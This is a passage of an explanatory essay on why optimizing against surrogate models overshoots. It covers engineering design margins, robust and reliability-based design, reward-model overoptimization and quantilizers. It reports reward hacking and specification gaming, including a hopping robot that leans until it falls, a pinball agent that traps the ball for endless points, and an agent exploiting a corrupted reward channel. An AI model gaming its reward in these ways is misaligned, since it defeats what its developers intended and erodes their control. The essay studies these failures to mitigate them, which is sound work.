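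On the superconductor and DNA problems, though, plain climbing beat the conservative models, but only slightly in two of the three cases. Another old method, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES run against a learned surrogate, had the highest average of any method on the Ant problem, 1.712, but its results varied enormously between runs. On the other robot it scored 0.725, below the best past design. An engineer can't tell in advance from the training file which kind of problem this is.

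The benchmark also makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because it picks the best of the 128 proposals by their true scores. An engineer who can build only one of them can't choose that way. The benchmark also reports only true scores, so it doesn't measure how far the surrogate's predictions had drifted from them.

### Learning the order instead of the value

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 starts from the observation that a search only needs a surrogate to rank designs correctly. Adding 100 to every prediction makes a surrogate very inaccurate but doesn't change which designs the search selects.

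Lyu and colleagues show how weak the link between the two can be. Suppose each good design is truly better than each poor one by at least γ. The surrogate can put a pair in the wrong order only if at least one of its two predictions is off by γ/2 or more. The chance of a wrong order is therefore at most

(4/γ²) × (mean squared error on good designs + mean squared error on poor designs)

If both mean squared errors are 0.01, the formula gives an upper limit of 8 per cent when γ is 1, but 800 per cent when γ is 0.1, which is no limit. Small average errors are therefore reassuring only when a wide gap separates the good designs from the rest.

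Their method, *distribution-aware ranking*, trains the surrogate on pairs of designs, most of which match a high-scoring past design with a lower-scoring one. Training penalizes the surrogate whenever it doesn't score the better design higher by at least a set amount. On the same five problems, the method had the best average rank among the seven recent methods they tabulated. Lyu and colleagues also argue from theory that ranking has tighter guarantees than predicting values, but these guarantees are upper limits on the error, and a tighter limit doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller.

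Ranking doesn't solve the fan problem, because a model that orders the three past fans correctly, with steeper always better, will still recommend 60 degrees. Lyu and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained surrogates on the worst 60 per cent of points from a standard two-variable test function. For all three training methods, including their own, wrong orderings became more common with distance from the data. They conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimism when the best designs lie far from the data.

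A ranking model also has no absolute scale, so it can't estimate a safety margin. An engineer who needs the stress to stay below 125 would have to predict the stress with a separate model, and the search could exploit that model instead.

Other researchers try to get the slope right, because a climbing search follows it. The slope is hard to learn from few examples. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) therefore generate many artificial functions that resemble the real one near the data. They train a surrogate on uphill and downhill paths through these functions, then adjust it with the real data. They report significantly better designs than earlier methods when data are scarce. The approach assumes that the real function still resembles the artificial ones farther from the data, which would be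 false for a fan that stalls.

Some functions provably cannot be minimized well from random samples, even though they are easy to learn accurately on average. Qian and colleagues review results by Balkanski and Singer, who constructed such functions with values between 0 and 1. The functions are easy to minimize for anyone who knows them, but no algorithm given a reasonable number of random samples can reliably find a point whose value is within about 0.5 of the minimum. The position of the minimum depends on details that hardly affect the function elsewhere, so the samples almost never reveal them.

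Accuracy is enough if it holds in the right places. Qian and colleagues prove that for a bowl-shaped function, a search that follows the surrogate's slope for T steps ends within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the true minimum. Here D is the width of the permitted range, G is the greatest steepness of the real function, and ζ is the largest error in the surrogate's slope along the path that the search takes. The first term shrinks as the search continues, while the second remains. Errors anywhere off the path don't matter. Unfortunately the path runs through designs that nobody has measured, so an engineer can't check ζ beforehand. Their practical method builds plausible search paths out of past designs and trains on those, and they are careful to say that the theorem motivates this method without guaranteeing it.

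### Predicted and simulated performance

Song and colleagues use the term "optimization illusion" for a search that succeeds on the surrogate but fails in the simulator. The surrogate predicts an error close to zero for the chosen layout, but the electromagnetic simulator gives an error far above zero. This can happen even if the surrogate did well on held-out test data. They attribute it to the search leaving the region covered by the training data, especially near the best achievable performance. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves of an inductor's quality against frequency have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted just enough to miss the target.

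Song and colleagues measured a related gap in models that predict a layout from a desired response. Several layouts can produce the same response, and a network that minimizes squared error outputs their average. If coils of two and three turns would both work, it may propose two and a half, which is impossible to build. When they simulated the layouts that such a network proposed, the error was 12.9 per cent. A model that predicts several separate possibilities reduced it to 2.7 per cent. Their procedure ends with a full simulation of the chosen layout, and searches again if the layout fails.

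Another approach is to keep the search close to the training data. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, trained five neural networks on part of a database of 150,000 runs of Tornado, a program that estimates the airflow around a wing. They rejected any new wing whose average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data was greater than that of 95 per cent of a separate set of ordinary examples. The search examined 16,384 shapes at three speeds. About 82 per cent passed the distance test, and 2,998 met all the requirements.

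They chose the 20 wings before simulating any of them, then ran Tornado on each wing at all three speeds. Errors are in standard deviations of the quantity predicted.

| Wings tested | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random test designs | 0.0223 |
| Wings chosen by the search | 0.0228 |
| Deliberately unusual designs | 0.0595 |

The search had hardly increased the error, though the comparison is slightly loose because the standard deviations come from different sets of wings. All 20 wings met every requirement at every speed. For the wing with the least drag, the surrogate's cautious upper estimate was 29.8 newtons and the simulated drag was 27.2. That wing's span was 19.9 metres, close to the permitted maximum of 20, as would normally happen in a search for low drag.

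The networks' estimates of their own accuracy were much worse. Ranges based on how much the five networks' predictions differed were supposed to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but they contained all 14 quantities used in the optimization in only 10 of the 60 runs. After Fath Lipaei and colleagues widened the ranges using separate simulations, the ranges contained all 14 in 58 runs. Both misses were optimistic, with drag 1.6 and 0.2 per cent above the top of the range.

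Since every chosen wing obeyed the distance limit, the 60 runs can't show how much the limit contributed to this success. They also don't test Tornado's accuracy, because Tornado both generated the training data and evaluated the chosen wings. Tornado ignores air friction on the wing's surface, so the runs would not detect a design that exploited this omission.

### A nearly perfect model that picks the worst design

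Engineers usually decide whether to trust a surrogate by its average accuracy on random designs. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in a few lines that a surrogate can have almost perfect average accuracy even when the design chosen with it is the worst possible.

A surrogate can have an R² close to 1 and still lead a search to a design that fails. Suppose that half of 10,000 designs work and have a value of 1, and the other half fail and have a value of 0. A surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it gives one failing design a value of 1.1. R² is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences from the average value. The first sum is 1.1², or 1.21, and the second is 10,000 × 0.5², or 2,500, so R² is 0.9995. The search still picks that failing design, because 1.1 is the highest prediction.

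A surrogate with large prediction errors can also lead to the right choice. Suppose there are two designs, with true values of 0 and 1, and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3. Its R² is −7, far worse than predicting the average every time, but choosing the design with the higher prediction still gives the better design.

Two surrogates can have the same mean squared error even though one leads a search to the best design and the other leads it to a worthless one. Suppose one design in a hundred is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The first surrogate is wrong by 0.2 about every design, so it values the good one at 0.8 or more and the rest at 0.2 or less, and the search picks the good one. The second is right about 99 designs but values one worthless design at 2, so the search picks that one. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04. The average doesn't show whether the error is spread over many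 designs or concentrated in one, and a search for the highest predicted value will favour a design that the surrogate greatly overestimates.

Because these examples are contrived, Ma and Zhao also analyze ordinary random errors. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, they prove that the best of N predictions overstates its design's true value by at most σ√(2 ln(N + 1)) on average, where σ measures the size of the errors, however the errors depend on one another. They call this overstatement a "selection tax". They also prove that when the designs are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average overstatement is at least 0.63σz, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that only one normal value in N exceeds. For a thousand designs, the lower and upper bounds are 2.0σ and 3.7σ, and the 3.24σ that the optimizer's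 curse produced for the thousand brackets lies between them.

### Testing the designs that the search picks

Suppose a surrogate badly overrates 1 per cent of all designs. Testing 100 random designs would find about one of these, and the surrogate would seem reliable. But if overrated designs always get the highest predictions, a search that picks the highest prediction among 100 random designs will choose an overrated one 63 per cent of the time, because that is the chance that the 100 include at least one.

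To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 per cent for such a search by testing random designs, an engineer would have to show that no more than about one design in 10,000 is overrated. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes some 30,000 tests without a failure. Ma and Zhao's alternative is to imitate the search. In each round, the engineer draws a fresh pool of 100 designs and tests only the one the surrogate rates highest. About 300 rounds without a failure are enough, because each round directly tests a design that the search would select.

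A second form of the audit checks whether the surrogate misses better designs. After testing the favourite, the engineer also tests one new random design and notes whether it beats the favourite by more than some tolerance. If this happens in 0.1 per cent of rounds, the chance that any of the 100 designs in a pool beats its favourite by that much is at most about 10 per cent. Certifying that 10 per cent bound takes nearly 6,000 tests. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can do fundamentally better in the worst case, so this guarantee would usually be too expensive for a bridge or an aircraft, though a rougher estimate would cost much less.

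Ma and Zhao tested this on three problems where the true value of every candidate was already known. Two involved choosing the settings of a machine-learning program, and the third involved choosing among 15,625 neural-network designs. For each problem, they trained six kinds of surrogate on three amounts of data, with four random starts each. They trained half of the surrogates on a random sample of candidates and half only on candidates from the worse half, which resembles offline design. This gave 432 surrogates in total. They measured how much true value was lost when each surrogate was used to choose from pools of 100 candidates, and compared this loss with several measures of surrogate quality. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure puts the surrogates in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it is uninformative.

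| Measure of the surrogate | Rank correlation with the value lost, across six conditions |
|---|---|
| Audit of its favourites, thousands of rounds | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Audit of its favourites, 120 rounds | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| How often it misorders random pairs | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| R² | 0.33 to 0.80 |

R² was a fair guide for the two problems about program settings but a poor one for the neural-network designs, where it scored 0.38 and 0.33. The top row is less impressive than it looks because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, an audit with thousands of rounds is practically a rerun of the searches it is supposed to predict. The second row is the useful result, since an audit of 120 rounds is feasible in many fields and still beat R² in all six conditions.

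Even two surrogates made in the same way can differ completely in how often the candidates selected with them are overrated. Ma and Zhao fitted a simple linear model twice using the same method. On random candidates, one fit overrated 24.7 per cent and the other 25.2 per cent. Selecting from pools of 1,000 with the first never produced an overrated candidate, while selecting with the second always did. An audit therefore applies to one fitted model, and it stops being valid when someone retrains that model or changes the source of the candidates.

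The same problem affects error ranges calibrated on random designs, like those for the glider wings. Ma and Zhao tested a standard method that sets a floor that the true value should fall below no more than 20 per cent of the time. The floor held for random candidates, but for candidates selected using the surrogate, the true value fell below it in up to 99 per cent of cases. So Fath Lipaei and colleagues were right to treat their 58 successes out of 60 as an observation about those wings, and to claim no guarantee for other wings that a search might select.

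Correcting a surrogate also works best when it starts with the designs the surrogate rates highest. In one set of simulations, Ma and Zhao made a perfect surrogate overrate some designs, then replaced its predictions with true values one at a time. Starting with the highest predictions restored a satisfactory audit after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting designs at random had not restored one in any case after 6,400.

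Using a surrogate to check its own predictions doesn't work. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a program treats the model's predictions as measurements, becomes more confident each time those predictions agree with each other, and certifies the wrong design without any real tests. They also describe a recent case from materials science. A model screened millions of possible crystals, and an automated laboratory guided by its rankings reported dozens of new compounds. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

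All of this assumes that the engineer has a test that gives the true answer. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, the test was a table of completed training runs. For a wing, the test may be another simulator. An audit of Sims's swimmers in his own simulator would have found nothing wrong.

### Reward models

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from reward models, the surrogates for human judgement that learn from comparisons between pairs of a language model's answers. Gao and colleagues, who took a large reward model's scores as the true ones, found a formula for the rise and fall that they saw when they selected by smaller models. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. If a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score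 follows

true score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the surrogate. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with n, the decline is slow too. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, it would take about five million to lose the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself on the scores, the best formula was d × (α − β ln d), which puts the gain back at zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger surrogates reached higher peaks, but surrogates of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model had little effect between the two sizes compared, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.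 Both models peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between surrogate and true scores.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall well beyond this set-up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it even in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, where it can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

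Gao and colleagues had no neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about any other answer the data reveal nothing. Even a perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M. Limiting the divergence to K puts a second ceiling on the gain, and together they give

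gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's ceiling by only 38 per cent. Real gains from more data thus grow about as slowly as the false gains from comparing more candidates. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting K grow in step with ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of what the data could support and a larger one risks chasing the surrogate's errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

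Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a doubtful guide to how well a reward model will work in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with others that answer at once. The reasoning models did better on fixed tests but usually gave worse results when a language model was trained against their verdicts. Partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones.

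## Ways to keep a margin, and what each one covers

Checking the designs that score highest on a surrogate can take hundreds of tests, which is practical for computer programs but not for bridges. Engineers therefore usually build in protection beforehand, either by setting stricter requirements than the design's intended use calls for or by limiting how far the search may go.

### A safety factor on an incomplete formula

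Suppose the 12-metre steel tube, still with 4 square centimetres of metal, has to carry 50 kilonewtons. The engineer models only overall buckling and requires the overall buckling load to be some multiple of 50 kilonewtons. With the amount of metal fixed, the only way to meet the requirement is to widen the tube. The overall buckling load is proportional to the square of the radius, so doubling that load takes a radius √2 times as large. The load at which the wall buckles is inversely proportional to the square of the radius, so the same widening halves it.

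| Required safety factor | Radius | Overall buckling load | Wall buckling load | Real safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 cm | 50 kN | 169 kN | 1.0 |
| 2 | 19.1 cm | 100 kN | 84 kN | 1.7 |
| 3 | 23.4 cm | 150 kN | 56 kN | 1.1 |
| 4 | 27.0 cm | 200 kN | 42 kN | 0.8 |

Requiring a safety factor of 2 makes the tube stronger, but with a factor of 4 it collapses under its ordinary load, even though its calculated strength is 200 kilonewtons.

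If the engineer kept the radius at 13.5 centimetres and doubled the metal instead, the overall buckling load would again double, but the wall buckling load would quadruple, because it depends on the square of the metal area. The extra metal would also cover mistakes that nobody had thought of, such as a thin patch in the wall. An optimizer that minimizes weight will change the shape instead whenever doing so adds no weight. The safety factor then guarantees a fixed margin only against the failure in the formula.

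### Constraints that hold for a whole set of cases

Robust optimization replaces the single multiple with a set U of cases that the design must survive. If x is the design and u stands for everything uncertain, such as loads, material properties and errors in manufacture, the general problem is:

minimize: the largest value of f(x, u) for any u in U

subject to: gᵢ(x, u) ≤ 0 for every constraint i and every u in U

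In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) give three reasons to treat the data u as uncertain. The data may not be known yet, like the future loads on a bridge, or they may be hard to measure. Even if the data are exact, the factory may build something slightly different from the design x. They treat this last case as an error in the data, because making a part 5 per cent too large has the same effect on a linear constraint as making its coefficient 5 per cent too large.

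The choice of U determines how cautious the design is. Take a linear constraint a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≤ b, in which each coefficient aᵢ may be wrong by up to δᵢ. A *box* lets every coefficient take its worst value at once, so the protected constraint is

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + δ₁|x₁| + δ₂|x₂| + … ≤ b

An *ellipsoid* is a rounded set that leaves out the corners of the box, where many errors are extreme together. It gives

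a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + θ × √(δ₁²x₁² + δ₂²x₂² + …) ≤ b

where θ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The two robust versions of the 40-ring antenna used allowances of these two kinds.

Suppose a warehouse floor has to hold 100 pallets, each weighing 10 kilonewtons, give or take 2. With no allowance for error, the floor needs a capacity of 1,000 kilonewtons. The box raises this to 1,200, and an ellipsoid with θ equal to 3 raises it to 1,000 + 3 × √(100 × 2²), or 1,060. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the chance that the pallets weigh more than 1,060 kilonewtons is at most e^(−θ²/2), or 1.1 per cent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare θ with the engineer's habit of allowing three standard deviations.

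*The Price of Robustness* (Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, 2004) lets the designer choose a number Γ. Each constraint is then protected against any Γ of its n coefficients taking their worst values while the rest stay as stated. Setting Γ to zero gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to n gives the box. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of a violation is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With 100 pallets and a Γ of 30, the floor again needs 1,060 kilonewtons and the bound is again 1.1 per cent. This version has the advantage of keeping a linear program linear, whereas an ellipsoid turns it into a somewhat harder problem with square roots.

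Both of the smaller allowances work only if errors partly cancel, so only the box covers an error that all the pallets share. For example, if a faulty weighing machine under-reads every pallet by 1 kilonewton, the total is 1,100 kilonewtons and the floor is overloaded, even though each pallet is well within its stated range.

Robust optimization also requires more computation, because an uncertainty set with infinitely many cases creates infinitely many constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's main achievement was to show when these can be replaced by a few that a computer can handle, as they can for linear programs with ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. For some nonlinear problems with more complicated sets, finding the robust optimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves large instances efficiently.

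The guarantee covers only the cases in U. A robust optimum is still an optimum, so it tends to have no margin beyond the worst of those cases. The antennas survived errors twenty times larger than planned, but the method doesn't ensure this. The equations in the constraints also have to be right. If the tube's engineer allows for steel that is 10 per cent less stiff than expected, the column formula calls for a radius about 5 per cent larger. That change lowers the wall buckling load by 10 per cent, which the column formula doesn't take into account.

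### Whether robustness is cheap

For small uncertainties, we can estimate the loss from keeping a margin with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker multipliers. Protecting a constraint is like tightening its limit by the allowance, so the loss is roughly the multiplier times the allowance. On the cargo plane, the best load was ten tonnes each of parts and parcels, which earned 9,000 dollars, and a cubic metre of space was worth 50 dollars. If every cargo may take up 5 per cent more space than stated, the allowance for the 100 cubic metres is 5 cubic metres, and the estimated loss is 250 dollars. Solving the problem again with the larger volumes gives 10.8 tonnes of parts and 9.2 tonnes of parcels, which earn 8,762 dollars, so the actual loss is 238 dollars, or 2.6 per cent.

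Ben-Tal and Nemirovski expect robustness to be "nearly costless" in many applications, because practical problems often have many nearly optimal solutions, some of which tolerate errors much better than others. Protecting the wall-mounted console against stray loads raised its compliance by only 0.24 per cent, and protecting the NETLIB programs worsened their objective values by at most 1 per cent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend trying the robust version even where an occasional violation would do little harm, since its objective value may be almost as good.

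The hanging bar is a simple counterexample. If its load may be 5 per cent higher than stated, it needs 5 per cent more metal, because adding metal is the only way to strengthen it. Designing for robustness also removed most of the antenna's calculated performance and made the five-sided pyramid 56 per cent more compliant under its listed loads.

These cases differ in how much freedom the design has left once it is nearly optimal. A linear program with a thousand variables usually has many solutions with almost the same objective value, some of which depend less on any one number, while a bar with a single variable has no such alternatives. The range of errors or loads the design must tolerate also matters, and the favourable results mostly involve small data errors or small stray loads. So it seems reasonable to expect that protecting against slightly wrong numbers will sacrifice little performance,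 and that protecting against substantially different conditions will sacrifice more.

### Designing to a probability

A safety factor of 1.8 can be generous or reckless, depending on how much the load varies. Reliability-based design sets a target for the probability of failure instead. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, describes the method with a *limit state function* g, which is positive as long as the structure holds and negative once it has failed. The probability of failure and the *reliability index* β are two ways to express the same thing:

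P(failure) = P(g < 0) = Φ(−β)

Here Φ(−β) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than β standard deviations below its average. If the strength R and the load S are independent and normal, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, then

β = (μ(R) − μ(S)) / √(σ(R)² + σ(S)²)

Suppose a column fails at exactly 180 kilonewtons, and the greatest load on it over its lifetime averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Then β is 4 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation is 40 instead, β is 2 and the chance is 1 in 44. Vrouwenvelder gives 10^(−β) as a quick estimate of the chance of failure for β between 1 and 4, and it is accurate to within a factor of about three.

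The column has a safety factor of 1.8 in both cases. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* therefore argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor, because the ratio of strength to load is a distribution and no single value of it has engineering significance.

The weak point is the far end of the distributions, where engineers have the least data. Hansson calls attention to *distribution arbitrariness*: measurements of a material are often too few to distinguish one plausible curve from another, such as a gamma from a lognormal. The curves hardly differ in the middle but can differ enormously in the tails. For the column's load, with the same average of 100 and standard deviation of 20, three common choices give:

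| Assumed distribution of the load | Chance that it exceeds 120 | Chance that it exceeds 180 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.9% | 1 in 32,000 | 4.0 |
| Gamma | 15.7% | 1 in 2,200 | 3.3 |
| Lognormal | 15.4% | 1 in 900 | 3.1 |

An engineer could collect hundreds of measurements and still not know which row is true, even though their answers differ by a factor of 34. Optimization probably makes this worse. A search for the cheapest design with a calculated β of at least 4 will favour designs whose dangers the engineer has described with too thin a tail, just as optimization favoured the brackets with lucky errors.

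The usual way of calculating β can give too high a value. Engineers convert every uncertain quantity into a standard normal one, then search for the combination of values closest to the origin at which the structure fails. β is the distance from the origin to that point. This search is itself an optimization, and Vrouwenvelder warns that it can settle on a more distant point without anyone noticing. The method also has to treat each failure mode separately before combining them. If ten independent modes each have a β of 4, as optimization would tend to produce, the structure as a whole has about a 1 in 3,200 chance of failure and a β of 3.4.

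Vrouwenvelder divides hazards into those that engineers foresee and deal with, those known in principle but overlooked or ignored, and those nobody could foresee. A calculated probability covers only the hazards in its model. Engineers rarely have enough data even on these, so he interprets the probabilities as degrees of belief, which engineers should update as they inspect the structure. He also notes that in practice engineers still rely on other safeguards, such as quality assurance.

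Hansson makes a stronger objection with an imaginary ship. Its builder has a convincing plan to make it unsinkable, and the risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they are expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. That reason alone can't settle which precautions to take, since any calculation may be wrong and a ship has limited room. But lifeboats are a good candidate because they can help whatever causes the ship to sink. Doorn and Hansson regard probabilities and safety factors as complementary. Probabilities are particularly useful for deciding which danger to deal with first and estimating how much a measure would help, even if their absolute values are doubtful.

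### Stopping at good enough

All the methods so far change the specification and then let the search run as hard as it can. Another approach is to leave the specification alone and restrain the search, most simply by stopping early. If an engineer starts with a tube of radius 5 centimetres and widens it gradually until the predicted strength reaches 75 kilonewtons, the final radius is 16.5 centimetres and the tube does carry that load. If the target is 100 kilonewtons, the search goes too far and the tube fails at 84 kilonewtons.

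*Satisficing* means accepting a design that meets a target instead of looking for the best one. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022) takes the idea from a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon. It also cites Schwartz and colleagues, who argued in 2011 that maximizing can be self-deceptive when the probabilities are uncertain. They proposed choosing the option that would still reach a satisfactory target under the greatest uncertainty. Robust optimization does the reverse, fixing the uncertainty and looking for the best guaranteed result.

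The cargo plane's owner might accept 8,500 dollars instead of 9,000 and look for the load that reaches this target with the most room for error in volume alone. That load is 11.7 tonnes of parts and 8.3 tonnes of parcels. It fills 90 cubic metres, so it still fits if every cargo takes up 11 per cent more space than stated. However, it weighs exactly 20 tonnes, the most the plane can lift, so the search has used up the margin in weight.

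*Robust Satisficing* applies a version of this to decisions based on limited data. The decision maker sets a target below the performance that looks achievable on the data, and the method finds the solution that comes closest to that target even when the true probabilities differ from those in the data. In tests on investment portfolios and supply network inventory, these solutions reduced the optimizer's curse and did better on new data than those from ordinary optimization.

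Satisficing is not inherently safer, though. *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* points out that anyone can rewrite a satisficing problem as an optimization problem with the same solutions, for instance by giving a score of 1 to every design that meets the target and 0 to all others. On this view, the important choice is what to satisfy and what to optimize. In the tube example, the widest tube, with a predicted strength of 368 kilonewtons, also meets a target of 75. Stopping early worked because the search started with ordinary tubes and moved away from them slowly. A program that tried radii in random order could have accepted a terrible tube.

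One way to keep a margin is to directly limit how far a new design can be from proven ones, as the glider designers did when they rejected wings unlike the training data. The measure of distance has to reflect what could go wrong. A limit on the average distance, like the Kullback-Leibler penalty used in training language models, can let through a few extreme cases with enormous errors.

### Quantilizers

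Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed a limit that avoids this problem, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of options that people trust, such as the designs that a firm's engineers would normally produce. It ranks the options by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to designs the engineers might have produced.

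The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of design a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Drawing from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any design by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

Q(a₁)c(a₁) + Q(a₂)c(a₂) + … ≤ (D(a₁)c(a₁) + D(a₂)c(a₂) + …) / q

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which designs cause it.

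Suppose one in 10,000 of a firm's ordinary designs has a hidden flaw that would cause a collapse, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The table gives the average gain in score, in standard deviations, and the highest possible chance of choosing a flawed design.

| q | Average gain in score | Greatest chance of a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
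| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100% |

The last column shows the worst case, in which all the flawed designs have the highest scores. The risk rises tenfold from each row to the next, while the gain in score grows more and more slowly, so a mild quantilizer gets a large part of the benefit for a small part of the risk. Suppose a standard deviation of score is worth $1,000 and a collapse costs $1 million. Imitation then has an expected hidden cost of $100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gains $1,755 with an expected hidden cost of at most $1,000, while one with q = 0.01 gains $2,665 with an expected hidden cost of up to $10,000. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method is worthwhile only when some fairly common options are much better than average, and that otherwise imitation gives the better guarantee.

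Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on risk achieves a higher expected score. If a rule may multiply each design's probability by at most 1/q, it does best by applying the full multiple to the highest-scoring designs until their probabilities total 1, which selects exactly the top fraction q. A rule that settles on one very unusual design has no useful limit on risk, since that design may be the one with the hidden harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that such rules include methods that maximize a weighted sum of the score and a reward for imitation.

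Comparing a limited number of candidates has nearly the same effect. If an engineer draws 100 designs from the trusted distribution and chooses the best, a given design can win only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its chance of being picked in a single draw. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 100 times that of a single draw, the same bound as for a quantilizer with a q of 0.01. The average gain is 2.51 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. The bound does not apply to the example of the brackets, where choosing among 100 candidates usually led to a negative margin, because the engineer trimmed the chosen bracket. It was as strong as the others until then, but the trimmed bracket was no longer a draw from the trusted distribution.

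*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a related rule, in which an AI agent chooses at random among states with a high reported reward, some of which is false. Suppose 1,000 states have a reported reward of at least 0.9 out of 1, but the true reward in 100 of them is 0. An agent that looks for the highest reported reward may settle in one of those 100 and earn nothing, while an agent that picks one of the 1,000 at random earns at least 0.81 on average. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't stay in one state and has to spend time travelling between good ones.

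### Objections to quantilizers

How well a quantilizer works depends on the trusted distribution. If the firm's past tubes all had radii between 5 and 15 centimetres, a quantilizer would choose one near 15, and its strength would be as predicted. If the distribution included every radius up to 36.6 centimetres equally often, every tube in the top tenth by predicted strength would have walls that buckle at less than 30 kilonewtons. The bound would still hold, but it would be useless because so many designs in the distribution are bad. A distribution of only ordinary tubes also can never yield a really new design, which is often the reason for using an optimizer.

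Taylor's theorem also assumes that no design has a hidden benefit. Suppose half of the ordinary designs have a hidden benefit of 10, such as an extra brace that the score doesn't reward, and the other half have a hidden harm of 10, so the hidden effects average zero. If the braced designs score lower because they weigh more, a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 will choose only the harmful ones. Carey extends the theorem to cover hidden benefits up to a known limit. If benefits have no limit but harms do, either pure imitation or pure maximizing gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

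MIRI acknowledges that repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 chooses each of a bridge's ten parts separately. No single part is more than ten times as likely as in ordinary practice, but a particular combination of ten parts can be ten billion times as likely. The bound is useless if the danger lies in the combination, as it does when buckling modes interact. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harms from different decisions are independent, so it does not cover parts that interact.

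Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned forwards. A program trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball program could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, outperformed the maximizers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with a q of 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. But the quantilizers had only a few hundred pinball demonstrations and could copy the best ones only approximately, so the results tested the method in practice more than the theorem.

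### The argument for a principled limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. A trained model never fully achieves its training objective, because the model is finite, the data are a sample and training stops before reaching the optimum. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Whether strong optimization is then useful, useless or harmful depends mainly on whether the error has a heavier tail than the goal. Nobody can measure that tail, because nobody can write down the goal, so developers can't tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training early, to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size. For systems that act on their own, they expect the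 harm to be a loss of human control.

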